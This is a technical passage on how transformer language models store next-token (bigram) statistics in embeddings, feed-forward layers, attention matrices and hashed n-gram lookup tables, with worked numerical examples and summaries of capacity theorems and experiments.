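The formula holds approximately for random outputs in many dimensions. Random embeddings have overlaps of about 1/√d, so the sum is about V/d. Bietti and colleagues used 65 characters and 128 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.82. The cosine falls to 0.71 when V = d, and to 0.12 with the smallest GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions.

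The logits suffer more than this, because the unembedding vectors overlap too. Carrying the same calculation through W_U, for V well above d, gives each logit a random error of roughly

s √n / d,

where n is the number of nonzero entries in the stored table and s is their typical size. The free constant in each row can set the entries for unseen pairs to zero. If that leaves the 130 million pairs that occur in the web text mentioned earlier, the error at 768 dimensions is about 15 times the size of a typical entry. At 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, the error would still be about as large as the entries themselves. This treats the entries as unrelated to one another, which real ones are not, so it is only a rough guide.

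Training can find better matrices than the outer-product formula. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) studies the simpler task of matching each input to one correct output. The formula gives correct outputs high scores on average, but the scores vary widely, so some fall below the score of an incorrect output. The best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest incorrect one. Storing a bigram table, however, requires more than giving the correct output the highest score, and a 768 by 768 matrix has only about 590,000 weights to fit 130 million entries.

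### What the layer adds

The softmax bottleneck still applies, so extra hidden neurons cannot raise the rank of the logit table above d.

A pure bigram model with untied embeddings doesn't need the feed-forward layer. If h_i is the final stream after token i, deleting the layer and using h_i as that token's embedding gives the same logits. In the three-token example, the embeddings would be the third column of the table above, as in the zero-layer model in the previous section.

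The layer becomes useful when the embeddings cannot take those values, as with weight tying. A tied direct path cannot store the three-token table in any number of dimensions, but with a feed-forward layer two dimensions are enough. Suppose the embeddings and the unembedding rows are both (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If the layer moves the stream to (0.511, 2.688) after A, the logits are 0.511, 2.457 and 1.204. The differences from A's logit are 1.946 and 0.693, which match row A. Suitable vectors exist for the other two rows.

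Attention heads also use the embeddings, so two tokens with identical rows in the bigram table may still need different embeddings. With a typical W_U, which has far more rows than columns, only one final stream vector produces a given row, so a direct path that stores the table exactly must give both tokens the same embedding. No later component could then tell them apart, and an attention head that looks for earlier occurrences of one would also find the other. A feed-forward layer lets the tokens have different embeddings, because a separate neuron can respond to each and write what is needed to reach the same final vector.

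### Key-value memories in trained models

The one-neuron-per-token layer is a special case of a key-value memory, which is a common way to interpret feed-forward layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call each neuron's input weights a key and its output weights a value. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the stream. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still defines a neuron this way. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) applies the same interpretation to W_F, whose keys are token embeddings and whose values are rows of log-probabilities.

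Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, found the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the texts that activated a neuron often ended in the same word. One neuron in the first layer, for example, responded to texts ending in "substitutes", much as a neuron in a bigram lookup would.

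The values fit a bigram table less well. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embeddings to get a prediction, then checked whether its top token matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. So the neurons that depend most on the last word mostly don't have values that can be read as next-word predictions. The researchers suggest that lower layers may represent information differently, in which case this method would miss predictions that later layers translate.

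The model used many neurons at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. Each token could not have had its own neuron, because the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens was larger than the number of neurons in all the layers combined.

In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) made the lookup explicit by training models whose feed-forward layers receive only the current token's embedding. Each of these layers' outputs depends only on that token, so after training the researchers could compute it once for all 128,256 tokens and store the results as a table. Here too, tokens shared neurons, and grouping tokens by the neurons they activated produced groups such as punctuation marks, personal names and places.

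Removing context from these layers made the model's predictions worse. After 50 billion tokens of training, a model of this kind with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. It still did better than an ordinary transformer with 265 million parameters, which had a perplexity of 23.2. Only 245 million of the larger model's parameters remain active once the tables replace its feed-forward layers, so the lookups clearly contribute something. But they are not pure bigram tables, because attention heads in later layers can combine their output with information from other positions.

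## Storing the table in attention weights

An attention head contains two d by d matrices, and either can hold a bigram table. The OV matrix holds it the same way the linear feed-forward layer in the previous section does. The QK matrix holds it in the scores that set how much weight each token in the prompt gets, so the prediction also depends on which tokens the prompt contains.

### The table in the OV matrix

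Suppose a head puts all its weight on the current position. If x is the current token's one-hot vector, the head's output is W_OV W_E x, and the unembedding turns this into W_U W_OV W_E x. Like the direct path, W_U W_OV W_E is a V by V matrix with one column of logits for each current token. The two add up to

W_U (I + W_OV) W_E x.

If the embedding and unembedding vectors are orthonormal, the associative-memory formula for W_F also works for W_OV. With one-hot vectors, subtracting the identity matrix again cancels the direct path.

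The head also needs a way to attend to its own position. It can use position vectors, and Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the present token or the previous one. It can also match on token identity. Suppose the QK matrix gives a score of 5 to any position that holds the current token and 0 to every other position. If the current token appears once in a ten-token prompt, that position gets 148/157, or 94%, of the weight after the softmax. Attending to earlier copies of the token does no harm, because each copy contributes the same column of the OV table.

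Attention weight on tokens other than the current one mixes their rows into the prediction. It also stops the subtracted identity matrix from cancelling the direct path exactly. For the prompt C, A, B, with one-hot vectors and attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the logits are 0.8 times row B of the log table plus 0.1 times each of the other two rows, plus (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) left over from the direct path. Softmax gives about (0.39, 0.37, 0.25) instead of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

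Trained models have heads of this kind. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a two-layer model with 16 heads and no feed-forward layers, and lists one of the 16 as a "current-token head". But attending to the current token doesn't prove that a head stores bigrams. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to the current token but have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices, so they write back roughly the negative of some of what they read. These heads may be removing information from the residual stream.

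### How head dimension limits the table

The OV matrix has rank at most d_h, the head dimension. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) make this limit explicit by writing the matrix as a sum of d_h outer products, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back.

One such product is enough for the "Barack Obama" correction in the tied model above, because the matrix M had a single nonzero entry, 5, and so has rank 1. A head can implement it with one value direction that reads "Barack" and one output direction that writes "Obama" scaled by 5. With orthonormal vectors, a 64-dimensional head can store 64 unrelated pairs. It can cover many more if the pairs follow a pattern, since one product can raise the logits of a whole class of tokens after another class, such as verbs after pronouns.

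A head only has to supply the part of the table that the direct path leaves out. It can do so exactly if adding some constant to each row gives that part a rank of d_h or less. Several heads can also supply it together, because their tables add. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer, so if all 12 attended to the current position, their combined table could have rank 768, the full width of the stream. But then no head in that layer would bring in information from other positions.

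Researchers can find out what trained OV matrices contain by computing W_U W_OV W_E and reading its largest entries. Dar and colleagues did this for a few hand-picked heads of the 384 in GPT-2 medium. The top token pairs in different heads involved word parts, gender, geography and other themes.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested the method more systematically on six language models and 20 relations, such as country to capital. For a pair like France and Paris, they checked whether "Paris" was among the highest-scoring tokens in the head's row for "France". The share of pairs that passed was the head's score for that relation. They then ran the models on short prompts and scored the heads' actual outputs the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations.

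Removing the heads that scored highest for mapping countries to capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 0.97 to zero, while removing random heads left it at 0.95. This is good evidence that the tables in OV matrices affect what models predict. But "Paris" rarely comes right after "France", so these are mostly tables of related words rather than bigram tables.

### Skip-trigrams

When a head attends to an earlier token, it adds that token's row of the OV table to the current prediction. Suppose A occurs earlier in the prompt and B is the current token. With one head, the logit for C is

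D(B, C) + a × O(A, C) + the contributions of the other attended tokens,

where D is the direct path's table, O is the head's OV table, and a is the weight that the head gives A when the current token is B. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram, because it involves three tokens and can skip any number of others between the first two.

One example is "Israel … K", which raises the logit for "nes" because Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. A bigram table has only one row for "K", whatever the text is about, but the head can make "nes" more likely when "Israel" has appeared earlier.

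A head cannot store an arbitrary table of skip-trigrams (A … B C), because its QK matrix links A to B and its OV matrix links A to C, but neither links all three. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the problem with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head that makes both more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

For example, suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 when the current word is "in" or "at", and the OV row for "keep" has an entry of 4 for both "mind" and "bay". After either word, the head then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", which multiplies the odds of each by about 7.4. The direct path can partly compensate by favouring "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", but this also changes the predictions in texts that don't contain "keep".

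The two tables alone also cannot give the size of a skip-trigram's effect. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a token's weight also depends on the other tokens in the prompt. If "keep" has a score of 2 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, "keep" gets 42% of the weight. Adding one token with a score of 5 reduces this to 4%, even though the row for "keep" is unchanged.

Most heads in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined were copying heads. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy significantly. When a copying head attends to a token, its OV matrix raises that token's logit. Its QK matrix favours tokens that could plausibly come next, so it holds something like a bigram table.

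### The table in the QK matrix

To store the table in the QK matrix exactly, set the score between the current token i and a key token j to log P(j|i). If the embeddings are orthonormal, this matrix does it:

W_QK = √d_h Σ_i Σ_j log P(j|i) w_E(i) w_E(j)ᵀ.

The factor √d_h cancels the division by √d_h in the attention formula. If the prompt contained every vocabulary item exactly once, softmax would turn the scores into P(j|i). With an OV matrix that returns each attended token's one-hot vector, the head would then output row i of the bigram table.

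*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) uses the same construction to prove that, for a sequence of n tokens with linearly independent vectors, a head with at least n dimensions can produce any pattern of positive attention weights. The construction sets each score to the logarithm of the desired weight, plus an arbitrary constant for each query. A head with fewer than n dimensions cannot produce some patterns.

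A particular table may need fewer dimensions. If the embeddings are linearly independent, the smallest head dimension that works is the rank of the log-odds table, just as in the zero-layer model. The three-token table needs two dimensions. Its queries are the earlier embeddings (1.946, 0.693), (−0.693, −0.693) and (0, 0.288) multiplied by √2, and its keys are the unembedding rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a real vocabulary, this limit on rank is much tighter than the softmax bottleneck, because d_h is usually a small fraction of d.

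This limit matters less if each token only has to attend to one correct target. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives every token a random key of +1s and −1s and makes each query equal to its target's key. With 64 dimensions, the target's score before scaling is 64, while other scores are typically around 8 in magnitude. Even across all pairs of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the highest score for a wrong target would be only about 46. With one-hot embeddings, the required head dimension grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size.

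Adler finds that when embeddings have to overlap, dividing a fixed number of dimensions among more heads reduces interference, even with one target per token. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues argue that small heads restrict a model, citing a BERT model whose score on a question-answering test fell from 90.9 with 8 heads to 90.5 with 32, at the same total size. The drop is small, and such results are weak evidence about bigrams in particular. However, a bigram table needs a whole row of correct weights rather than one correct target, so the rank limit applies to it in full.

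### What happens in a real prompt

A real prompt repeats some tokens and lacks most of the others. Each copy of token j has a score of log P(j|i), which becomes P(j|i) when exponentiated. If the prompt contains n_j copies, their total weight is

n_j P(j|i) / Σ_k n_k P(k|i).

In the prompt C A C B C A, the current token is the final A, and the counts of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 3. If row A of the table is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), multiplying each count by its entry gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. These sum to 1.5, so the weights are about 0.13, 0.47 and 0.40. B is still the most likely next token, but C's probability has doubled because C occurs three times.

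These counts record how often each token occurs anywhere in the prompt, not how often it follows A, so they are not a prompt table. To build a prompt table, the model must also match each position's previous token with the current one.

Longer prompts don't remove the distortion. In a long text generated from the three-token table, A, B and C have frequencies of about 0.32, 0.41 and 0.28. After A, the head's weights are close to (0.09, 0.77, 0.15), because B is common and is counted twice, once in the table and once in the prompt. Subtracting the logarithm of each token's usual frequency from its score would correct this, but only in prompts with typical token frequencies.

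A head that stores the table in its QK matrix and copies what it attends to can only copy tokens that are in the prompt. Adjusting the attention scores doesn't help, because absent tokens always have zero weight. When "Barack" is the first word of the prompt, for example, this head can only copy "Barack", whereas a head that stores the table in its OV matrix can predict "Obama".

### The context-conditioned Markov chain

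*From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies this behaviour as a "context-conditioned Markov chain". In an ordinary Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token's row of a fixed table. The context-conditioned version multiplies each entry in that row by the corresponding token's frequency in the text so far, then rescales the row to sum to 1. This is equivalent to the formula above, because dividing all the counts by the length of the prompt doesn't change the result.

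They prove that a simplified attention layer is equivalent to this chain. For any table without zeros, some QK matrix makes the layer's output match the chain's probabilities on every prompt. This matrix is unique apart from components that have no effect, such as a constant added to all of one token's scores. Conversely, every QK matrix corresponds to some table.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

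- The model is a single attention head with no direct path, feed-forward layer or position vectors.
- The value weights are the identity matrix, so the head returns a weighted average of the embeddings themselves.
- The embeddings are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least V.
- The output matrix maps each embedding to its own token's one-hot vector.
- The model uses the result directly as probabilities, with no final softmax.

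Their QK matrix can also be any d by d matrix, so head dimension doesn't limit its rank. Most of these conditions don't hold in real language models. The theorem therefore precisely describes what attention scores can do by themselves, but it doesn't show that trained models store bigrams this way.

The basic result still holds if some conditions change. Preventing the head from attending to the current position removes a bias towards repeating the current token. In the example, the final A no longer counts, so the counts become 1, 1 and 3, and the probabilities become about (0.07, 0.50, 0.43). With position vectors that the output matrix ignores, how much each occurrence counts depends on its position, so recent tokens can count more than distant ones.

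The chain behaves differently from a bigram model when it generates text, because each new token raises its own count and becomes more likely to appear again. Ildiz and colleagues analyse a case with two tokens, where both rows of the table give the less likely token a probability p below one half. With p = 0.4, a bigram model would keep producing that token 40% of the time. In the context-conditioned chain, that token's expected share after t tokens eventually falls below t^(−1/3), which equals 1% at a million tokens. Ildiz and colleagues suggest this explains why language models often repeat themselves.

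That explanation may not carry over to standard transformers, which end in a softmax. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer model with the same count-weighted attention, but with an ordinary softmax applied to its output. The softmax gives every token at least a fixed minimum probability, so no token's share can shrink to zero. If the logits are divided by a large enough number before the softmax, the token frequencies settle to the same values whatever the initial prompt. With a smaller divisor, they may never settle.

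### Probabilities where the model expects logits

The final softmax also causes a problem for the QK construction. Attention weights are probabilities, but the logits have to be logarithms of probabilities. If the model uses the example's output of (0.13, 0.47, 0.40) as logits, softmax turns it into about (0.27, 0.38, 0.35).

The error is far worse with a large vocabulary. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so no token can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another. With GPT-2's vocabulary, even a token with an attention weight of 1 would have a probability of only about 0.005%.

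In the QK construction, the attention weights themselves represent the bigram probabilities, so another part of the model has to convert them to log-probabilities. The OV construction avoids this step because its values are already log-probabilities, and the attention weight only selects a row of the table.

The simplest fix is to drop the final softmax and read the output linearly, as Ildiz and colleagues do. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) does the same in its main model, which computes a prompt table by averaging the one-hot vectors of attended tokens. This makes the mathematics exact, but language models normally use a final softmax to produce their predictions.

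For a more standard transformer, Varre and colleagues point out that attention alone computes the probabilities but not the logarithms that softmax needs. They add a feed-forward layer that replaces each entry x with log(|x| + ε), where ε is a small positive number. If the attention weight on token j is a_j, the final probability is

(a_j + ε) / (1 + Vε).

With ε = 0.01, the three-token example gives about (0.14, 0.46, 0.40), close to the target. The constant also gives tokens absent from the prompt a small probability, which prevents an infinite loss if one of them comes next. Larger vocabularies need a smaller ε. With 50,257 tokens, ε = 0.01 would put almost all the probability on absent tokens, while ε = 0.000001 would put about 5% on them in total.

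Varre and colleagues apply this layer to a vector with V entries, one per vocabulary item. An ordinary feed-forward layer comes before the unembedding and receives only d numbers, so when d is smaller than V, it has no separate entry for each token's probability. Even if it had them, a ReLU layer can only approximate the logarithm with straight segments, which takes several neurons per token.

A simpler approximation is to scale up the OV matrix, which has the same effect as multiplying all the attention weights by a constant. In the three-token example, a factor of 3.75 gives probabilities of about (0.14, 0.48, 0.38), which is nearly right. The approximation works best when the probabilities are similar, because the logarithm is nearly linear over a narrow range.

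With a large vocabulary, the factor has to be much bigger, because each of the roughly 50,000 absent tokens has a logit of 0. Multiplying the same three weights by 30 keeps the absent tokens' total probability below 4%, but B's probability rises from 0.47 to 0.85, C's falls from 0.40 to 0.11 and A's falls almost to 0. The three tokens are still in the correct order, which is enough for a model that only has to pick the most likely one.

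## What the table costs as the vocabulary grows

The entries in each row of a bigram table sum to 1, so any one of them follows from the rest. A full table therefore has V(V − 1) free numbers, which is almost V². A factorised table, meaning the two matrices of the zero-layer model, has 2Vd. The table below compares the two counts at d = 768 for the 65 characters that Bietti and colleagues used, for GPT-2, and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the vocabulary size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

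| Vocabulary | V | Cells in the full table | Numbers in the factorised table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 characters | 65 | 4,225 | 99,840 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 2.53 billion | 77 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 129,280 | 16.7 billion | 199 million |

Adding one token to GPT-2's vocabulary adds a row and a column to the full table, or about 100,000 cells, but only 1,536 numbers to the factorised one. Below 1,536 tokens, the factorised table at this width is larger than the full one, so experiments on single characters don't need factorising to save space.

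The smaller model can no longer set each cell independently, because its log table must have low rank and each weight affects many cells. Adjusting the unembedding row for "Obama" to correct its probability after "Barack" also changes its logit after most other tokens. Even so, trained models seem to need far fewer weights than there are cells, since the bigram subnetworks in the next section have only about 10 million weights.

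A model can manage with so few weights partly because most pairs of tokens never occur. A token that appears 1,000 times in a text can have at most 1,000 different successors, or 2% of a GPT-2 row. Common pairs such as "of the" also take up many of the positions in the text, which leaves fewer for other pairs. Chen and colleagues counted bigrams in 115 million tokens of RedPajama, a public collection of training text, using a table of about 16 million rows. A fixed formula assigned each bigram to a row more or less at random. Half of all occurrences fell in 0.33% of the rows, and half of the rows stayed empty. That implies roughly 11 million distinct bigrams, about 0.1% of the 9.8 billion possible.

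An ordinary computer program would save space by listing only the pairs that occur. For the web text mentioned earlier, this takes about 130 million probabilities, plus a record of which cell each one belongs to. The factorised table's 77 million numbers are a modest saving compared with that list. The factorised table also has the advantage of giving a probability to pairs missing from the training text.

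### One fixed successor per token

The table needs far less space if the model only has to rank the right successor first. Picking out one of 50,257 tokens takes 15.6 bits, so a list with one successor for every token takes about 98 kilobytes. Nichani and colleagues prove that if the successors are random, no model can reach zero loss with fewer bits than this. A model with less space does best to store the successors of the most frequent tokens. Its expected loss is then at least log V times the share of the text made up of tokens whose successors it couldn't store.

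How close a network gets to this limit depends on its embeddings. With one-hot embeddings, a d by d matrix can store only d successors, because there are only d one-hot vectors. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random embeddings, the same matrix can store d² successors, up to logarithmic factors. Letting embeddings overlap therefore greatly increases capacity, even though the overlap causes interference.

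The proof uses the outer-product sum from the feed-forward section, with a different successor for each of n tokens. The correct successor's score is about 1. As before, interference adds a random error of about √n/d to every score, because each of the other terms contributes the product of two overlaps, each about 1/√d.

With 768 dimensions and 10,000 tokens, a typical wrong score is about 0.13. The largest of 10,000 such scores is about 0.56, well below 1, so the right token still scores highest even though the retrieved vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.27 to the correct one. With all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens, the largest wrong score rises to about 1.36 and the lookup usually fails.

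A feed-forward layer with m hidden neurons can store about md successors, again up to logarithmic factors. In the proof, the first matrix is random, and the second makes the layer approximate an outer-product sum in which every input overlap is raised to a power. The current token's overlap with itself is 1 and stays 1 at any power. An overlap of 0.036, typical for 768 dimensions, falls to about 0.00005 when cubed, so interference from other tokens almost disappears if the layer has enough neurons for the approximation to hold.

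Nichani and colleagues also tested these predictions by training. They fixed random embeddings, trained each layer to map every token to itself, and searched for the largest number of tokens it could map with at least 99% accuracy. This task was as hard as any other one-to-one pairing, because each token's input and output vectors were independent. To store N tokens, d² in the single matrix and md in the feed-forward layer both had to grow in proportion to N log N.

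Real bigrams violate the single-matrix theorem's assumption that every token has a different successor. A comma, for example, is the most likely successor of many tokens. If k tokens share it, the outer-product sum contains k terms with the comma's output vector, whose overlap with itself is 1 instead of 1/√d. When the model looks up an unrelated token, the comma's score has an error of about √(k/d). At 768 dimensions, about 35 tokens sharing a successor are enough for that successor to outscore the correct one for at least one token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

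Choosing a better matrix helps only up to a point. With two possible successors, a linear layer has to separate the tokens into two groups with one flat boundary. For random embeddings and random groups, this works only up to about 2d tokens. Nichani and colleagues warn that the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about d when tokens share successors.

The theorem for feed-forward layers doesn't have this restriction. In an experiment with only 32 possible successors, the number of tokens a layer could store still grew in proportion to md. The nonlinearity therefore matters more for storing the most likely next token than the one-to-one results suggest.

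### The exact threshold for one matrix

The largest of n wrong scores is about √(2n log n)/d, using natural logarithms. Setting it equal to 1 gives

d² = 2n log n.

Two papers from May 2026 conjectured that this is the exact limit for large random problems, even for the best possible matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues derived it for a simplified version in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues proved it for the original problem in an August revision of *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). They showed that some matrix almost certainly retrieves every successor if d² is above 2n log n by any fixed percentage, and that almost certainly no matrix does if d² is below it by any fixed percentage.

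Barnfield and colleagues show that storage is possible above the threshold by starting with the outer-product sum, which already works for nearly every token. They then reserve a small share of the dimensions to store the few failed pairs again, weighting each pair by how far it fell short. These pairs barely interfere with one another because there are so few of them.

In the impossibility proof, each comparison between a right and a wrong score is a linear condition on the matrix. Below the threshold, there are positive multiples of these conditions whose left-hand sides cancel when added. The sum would then say that zero is greater than zero, so no matrix can satisfy all the conditions.

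The outer-product sum alone needs d² to exceed 8n log n, which means twice as many dimensions, because its scores vary so widely.

A single matrix needs about 1,043 dimensions, by the exact formula, to store a different successor for each of GPT-2's tokens, and about 1,745 for the tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The GPT-2 matrix would have about 22 weights per token, compared with 50,256 free numbers in each row of the bigram table.

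These figures are probably too high, because the formula becomes accurate only slowly as the problem grows. The networks that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored more pairs than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that subtracts 3n log log n from the right-hand side, which lowers the GPT-2 figure to about 850 dimensions.

Low-rank matrices can also store many pairs, which matters for attention heads because head dimension limits the rank of their OV matrices. Giorlandino and colleagues measure capacity as n log n / d², which is 0.50 for a full-rank matrix. Capacity falls only to 0.46 at half the full rank and 0.31 at a quarter. For the original problem, they prove that low-rank matrices can reach these values, but they don't prove that these values are the maximum.

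Barnfield and colleagues also consider a looser goal, where the right successor only has to rank near the top. The logarithm then disappears. According to their formula, a 768-dimensional matrix could place the right successor in the top 1% for nearly all of about 73,000 tokens, more than GPT-2's vocabulary. This could be enough if later layers refine the ranking.

### Whole distributions

Matching every probability is much more expensive. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, ask how many contexts a model with k parameters can handle if each context may have any next-token distribution without zeros. They prove that the answer is at most

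k / (V − 1).

A bigram table for a vocabulary of V tokens has one row for each current token. Each row has V − 1 free probabilities, so the table has V(V − 1). A smooth model needs at least that many parameters to represent every possible table. With fewer, it can represent almost none of them, just as a smooth curve can't fill a square.

The limit still applies if we allow small errors. For the usual smooth activation functions, a model with too few parameters can't represent some tables without an error of at least some fixed size. The theorem doesn't give that size, so the error may be too small to affect predictions.

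The bound applies to arbitrary tables, including those that look nothing like language, so storing a real bigram table for GPT-2's vocabulary may take far fewer than 2.53 billion parameters.

Madden and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with m hidden neurons can match any distributions for m contexts. The construction has three steps:

1. The embeddings and attention turn each context into a different nonzero number. A single dimension is enough for this.
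2. The hidden neurons turn these m numbers into m linearly independent vectors.
3. Solving a system of linear equations gives the output weights that map those vectors to the required logits.

The output matrix has one weight for each pair of neuron and vocabulary item, so the model has roughly mV parameters. This matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. With V contexts, the output matrix has V² weights and effectively contains the whole table.

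An ordinary transformer can't use this construction directly, because the hidden neurons in Madden and colleagues' model connect straight to the V logits, which avoids the softmax bottleneck.

The experiment used between 100 and 1,000 short stories, each cut to ten tokens, which gave 377 to 2,637 distinct contexts. The number of parameters needed to bring the training loss within 1% of its minimum grew roughly in line with the number of contexts.

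This supports the predicted scaling but is only a weak test of the theorem for whole distributions. The widest model had 512 hidden neurons, fewer than the number of contexts in every sample except the smallest. In such small samples, many contexts are probably followed by only one token, so the task is closer to storing one successor per context.

### Hashed n-gram tables

Every weight counted above takes up memory, and in a matrix product it also requires arithmetic for every token. A lookup avoids most of that arithmetic because it reads only the row it needs, so a model can have a very large table without becoming much slower.

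Engram is a design of this kind from DeepSeek and Peking University. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds it to a few layers of a transformer and leaves the embedding and unembedding unchanged.

At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, both including the current token. A 2-gram in Engram is therefore a pair of context tokens, which an n-gram model would use to predict a third. The transformer's embedding matrix is already a lookup table for a context of one token.

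Before the lookup, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. That still leaves billions of possible pairs and far more triples, so giving each one its own row is impractical.

Engram instead uses hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn the tokens' numbers into a row number. Unrelated n-grams can end up in the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two pairs that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others. Engram then joins the retrieved rows into one vector.

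That vector depends only on the last few tokens, so it may not suit the context, and shared rows add noise. Engram handles both problems with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales what it adds to the residual stream. One matrix turns the retrieved vector into a key k, and another turns it into a value v. With h as the current residual vector, and with h and k both normalised, the gate is

α = σ(h · k / √d),

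where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies v by α, applies a short filter across neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

With 2,560 dimensions, as in the main experiments, a small change in the angle between h and k has a large effect on the gate. Without learned scaling, the gate is 0.5 when h and k are at right angles, about 0.99 when their cosine similarity is 0.1, and less than 0.01 when it is −0.1.

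### How much the lookup tables help

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with mixture-of-experts models. Each feed-forward layer in these models consists of many separate networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Unused experts and unread table rows both take up memory without adding much computation, so a designer has to decide how to divide this memory between experts and the table.

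The team kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed and varied how the idle parameters were split between tables and experts. The loss was lowest when tables got about 20 to 25% of them. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 without tables to 1.7109 near the best split. Giving tables about 60% was roughly as good as having none, and giving them more made the model worse. Tables evidently can't replace most of the computation that experts do.

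They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts in each layer. The other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for lookup tables.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
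| HumanEval, programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA, facts about lesser-known subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The largest gain in this table is in reasoning, although one would expect a lookup table to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues think the lookup tables save the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases. They cite an earlier study in which a model took about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person.

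Comparisons of the two models' internal vectors support this explanation. The Engram model's fifth layer was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the other model, and its early layers gave predictions closer to the final output than the other model's did. Both results fit the idea that the lookup saves the model some layers of processing, but neither directly shows that this caused the higher reasoning scores.

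In a separate experiment, the loss fell steadily as the table grew from about 258,000 rows to 10 million, with no increase in computation per token. Row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model uses them. Storing a 100-billion-parameter table this way caused a slowdown of less than 3%.

### What the tables hold in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

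DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram in two of its layers and adds lookups for the last four tokens. Chen and colleagues report that its tables have 768 million rows of 256 numbers each, or about 197 billion numbers, nearly 12 times as many as a full bigram table for its vocabulary would have. The tables take up 203 GB, or 40% of the model's stored weights, but the model reads only 48 rows for each token.

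Each of these rows has only 256 numbers, and several n-grams may share a row, so a row is not a next-token distribution, which would need 129,280 probabilities. The model combines each row with others, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream. Later attention and feed-forward layers process it before the unembedding produces logits. A row can therefore help identify a person or a book without favouring any particular next word.

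Chen and colleagues tested how much the model relies on the tables by setting every row to zero. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 36.8 points, from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 14.4 points.

Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, ran the same kind of test and found a smaller drop on PopQA, from 44.2 to 20.9. Their different starting score suggests they ran the benchmark differently. The score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell only from 96.4 to 95.8.

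These drops measure how much a model depends on its tables, rather than how much it gains from having them. A model trained with tables is less likely to store the same facts elsewhere, so removing them leaves a gap that a model trained without tables might not have. In Cheng and colleagues' matched comparison, adding tables raised the PopQA score by only 0.2 points.

Removing n-gram tables can also disrupt a model more generally. When Han and colleagues removed them from another model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, its GSM8K score fell from 90.8 to 13.0, a drop that is hard to explain by the loss of stored facts alone.

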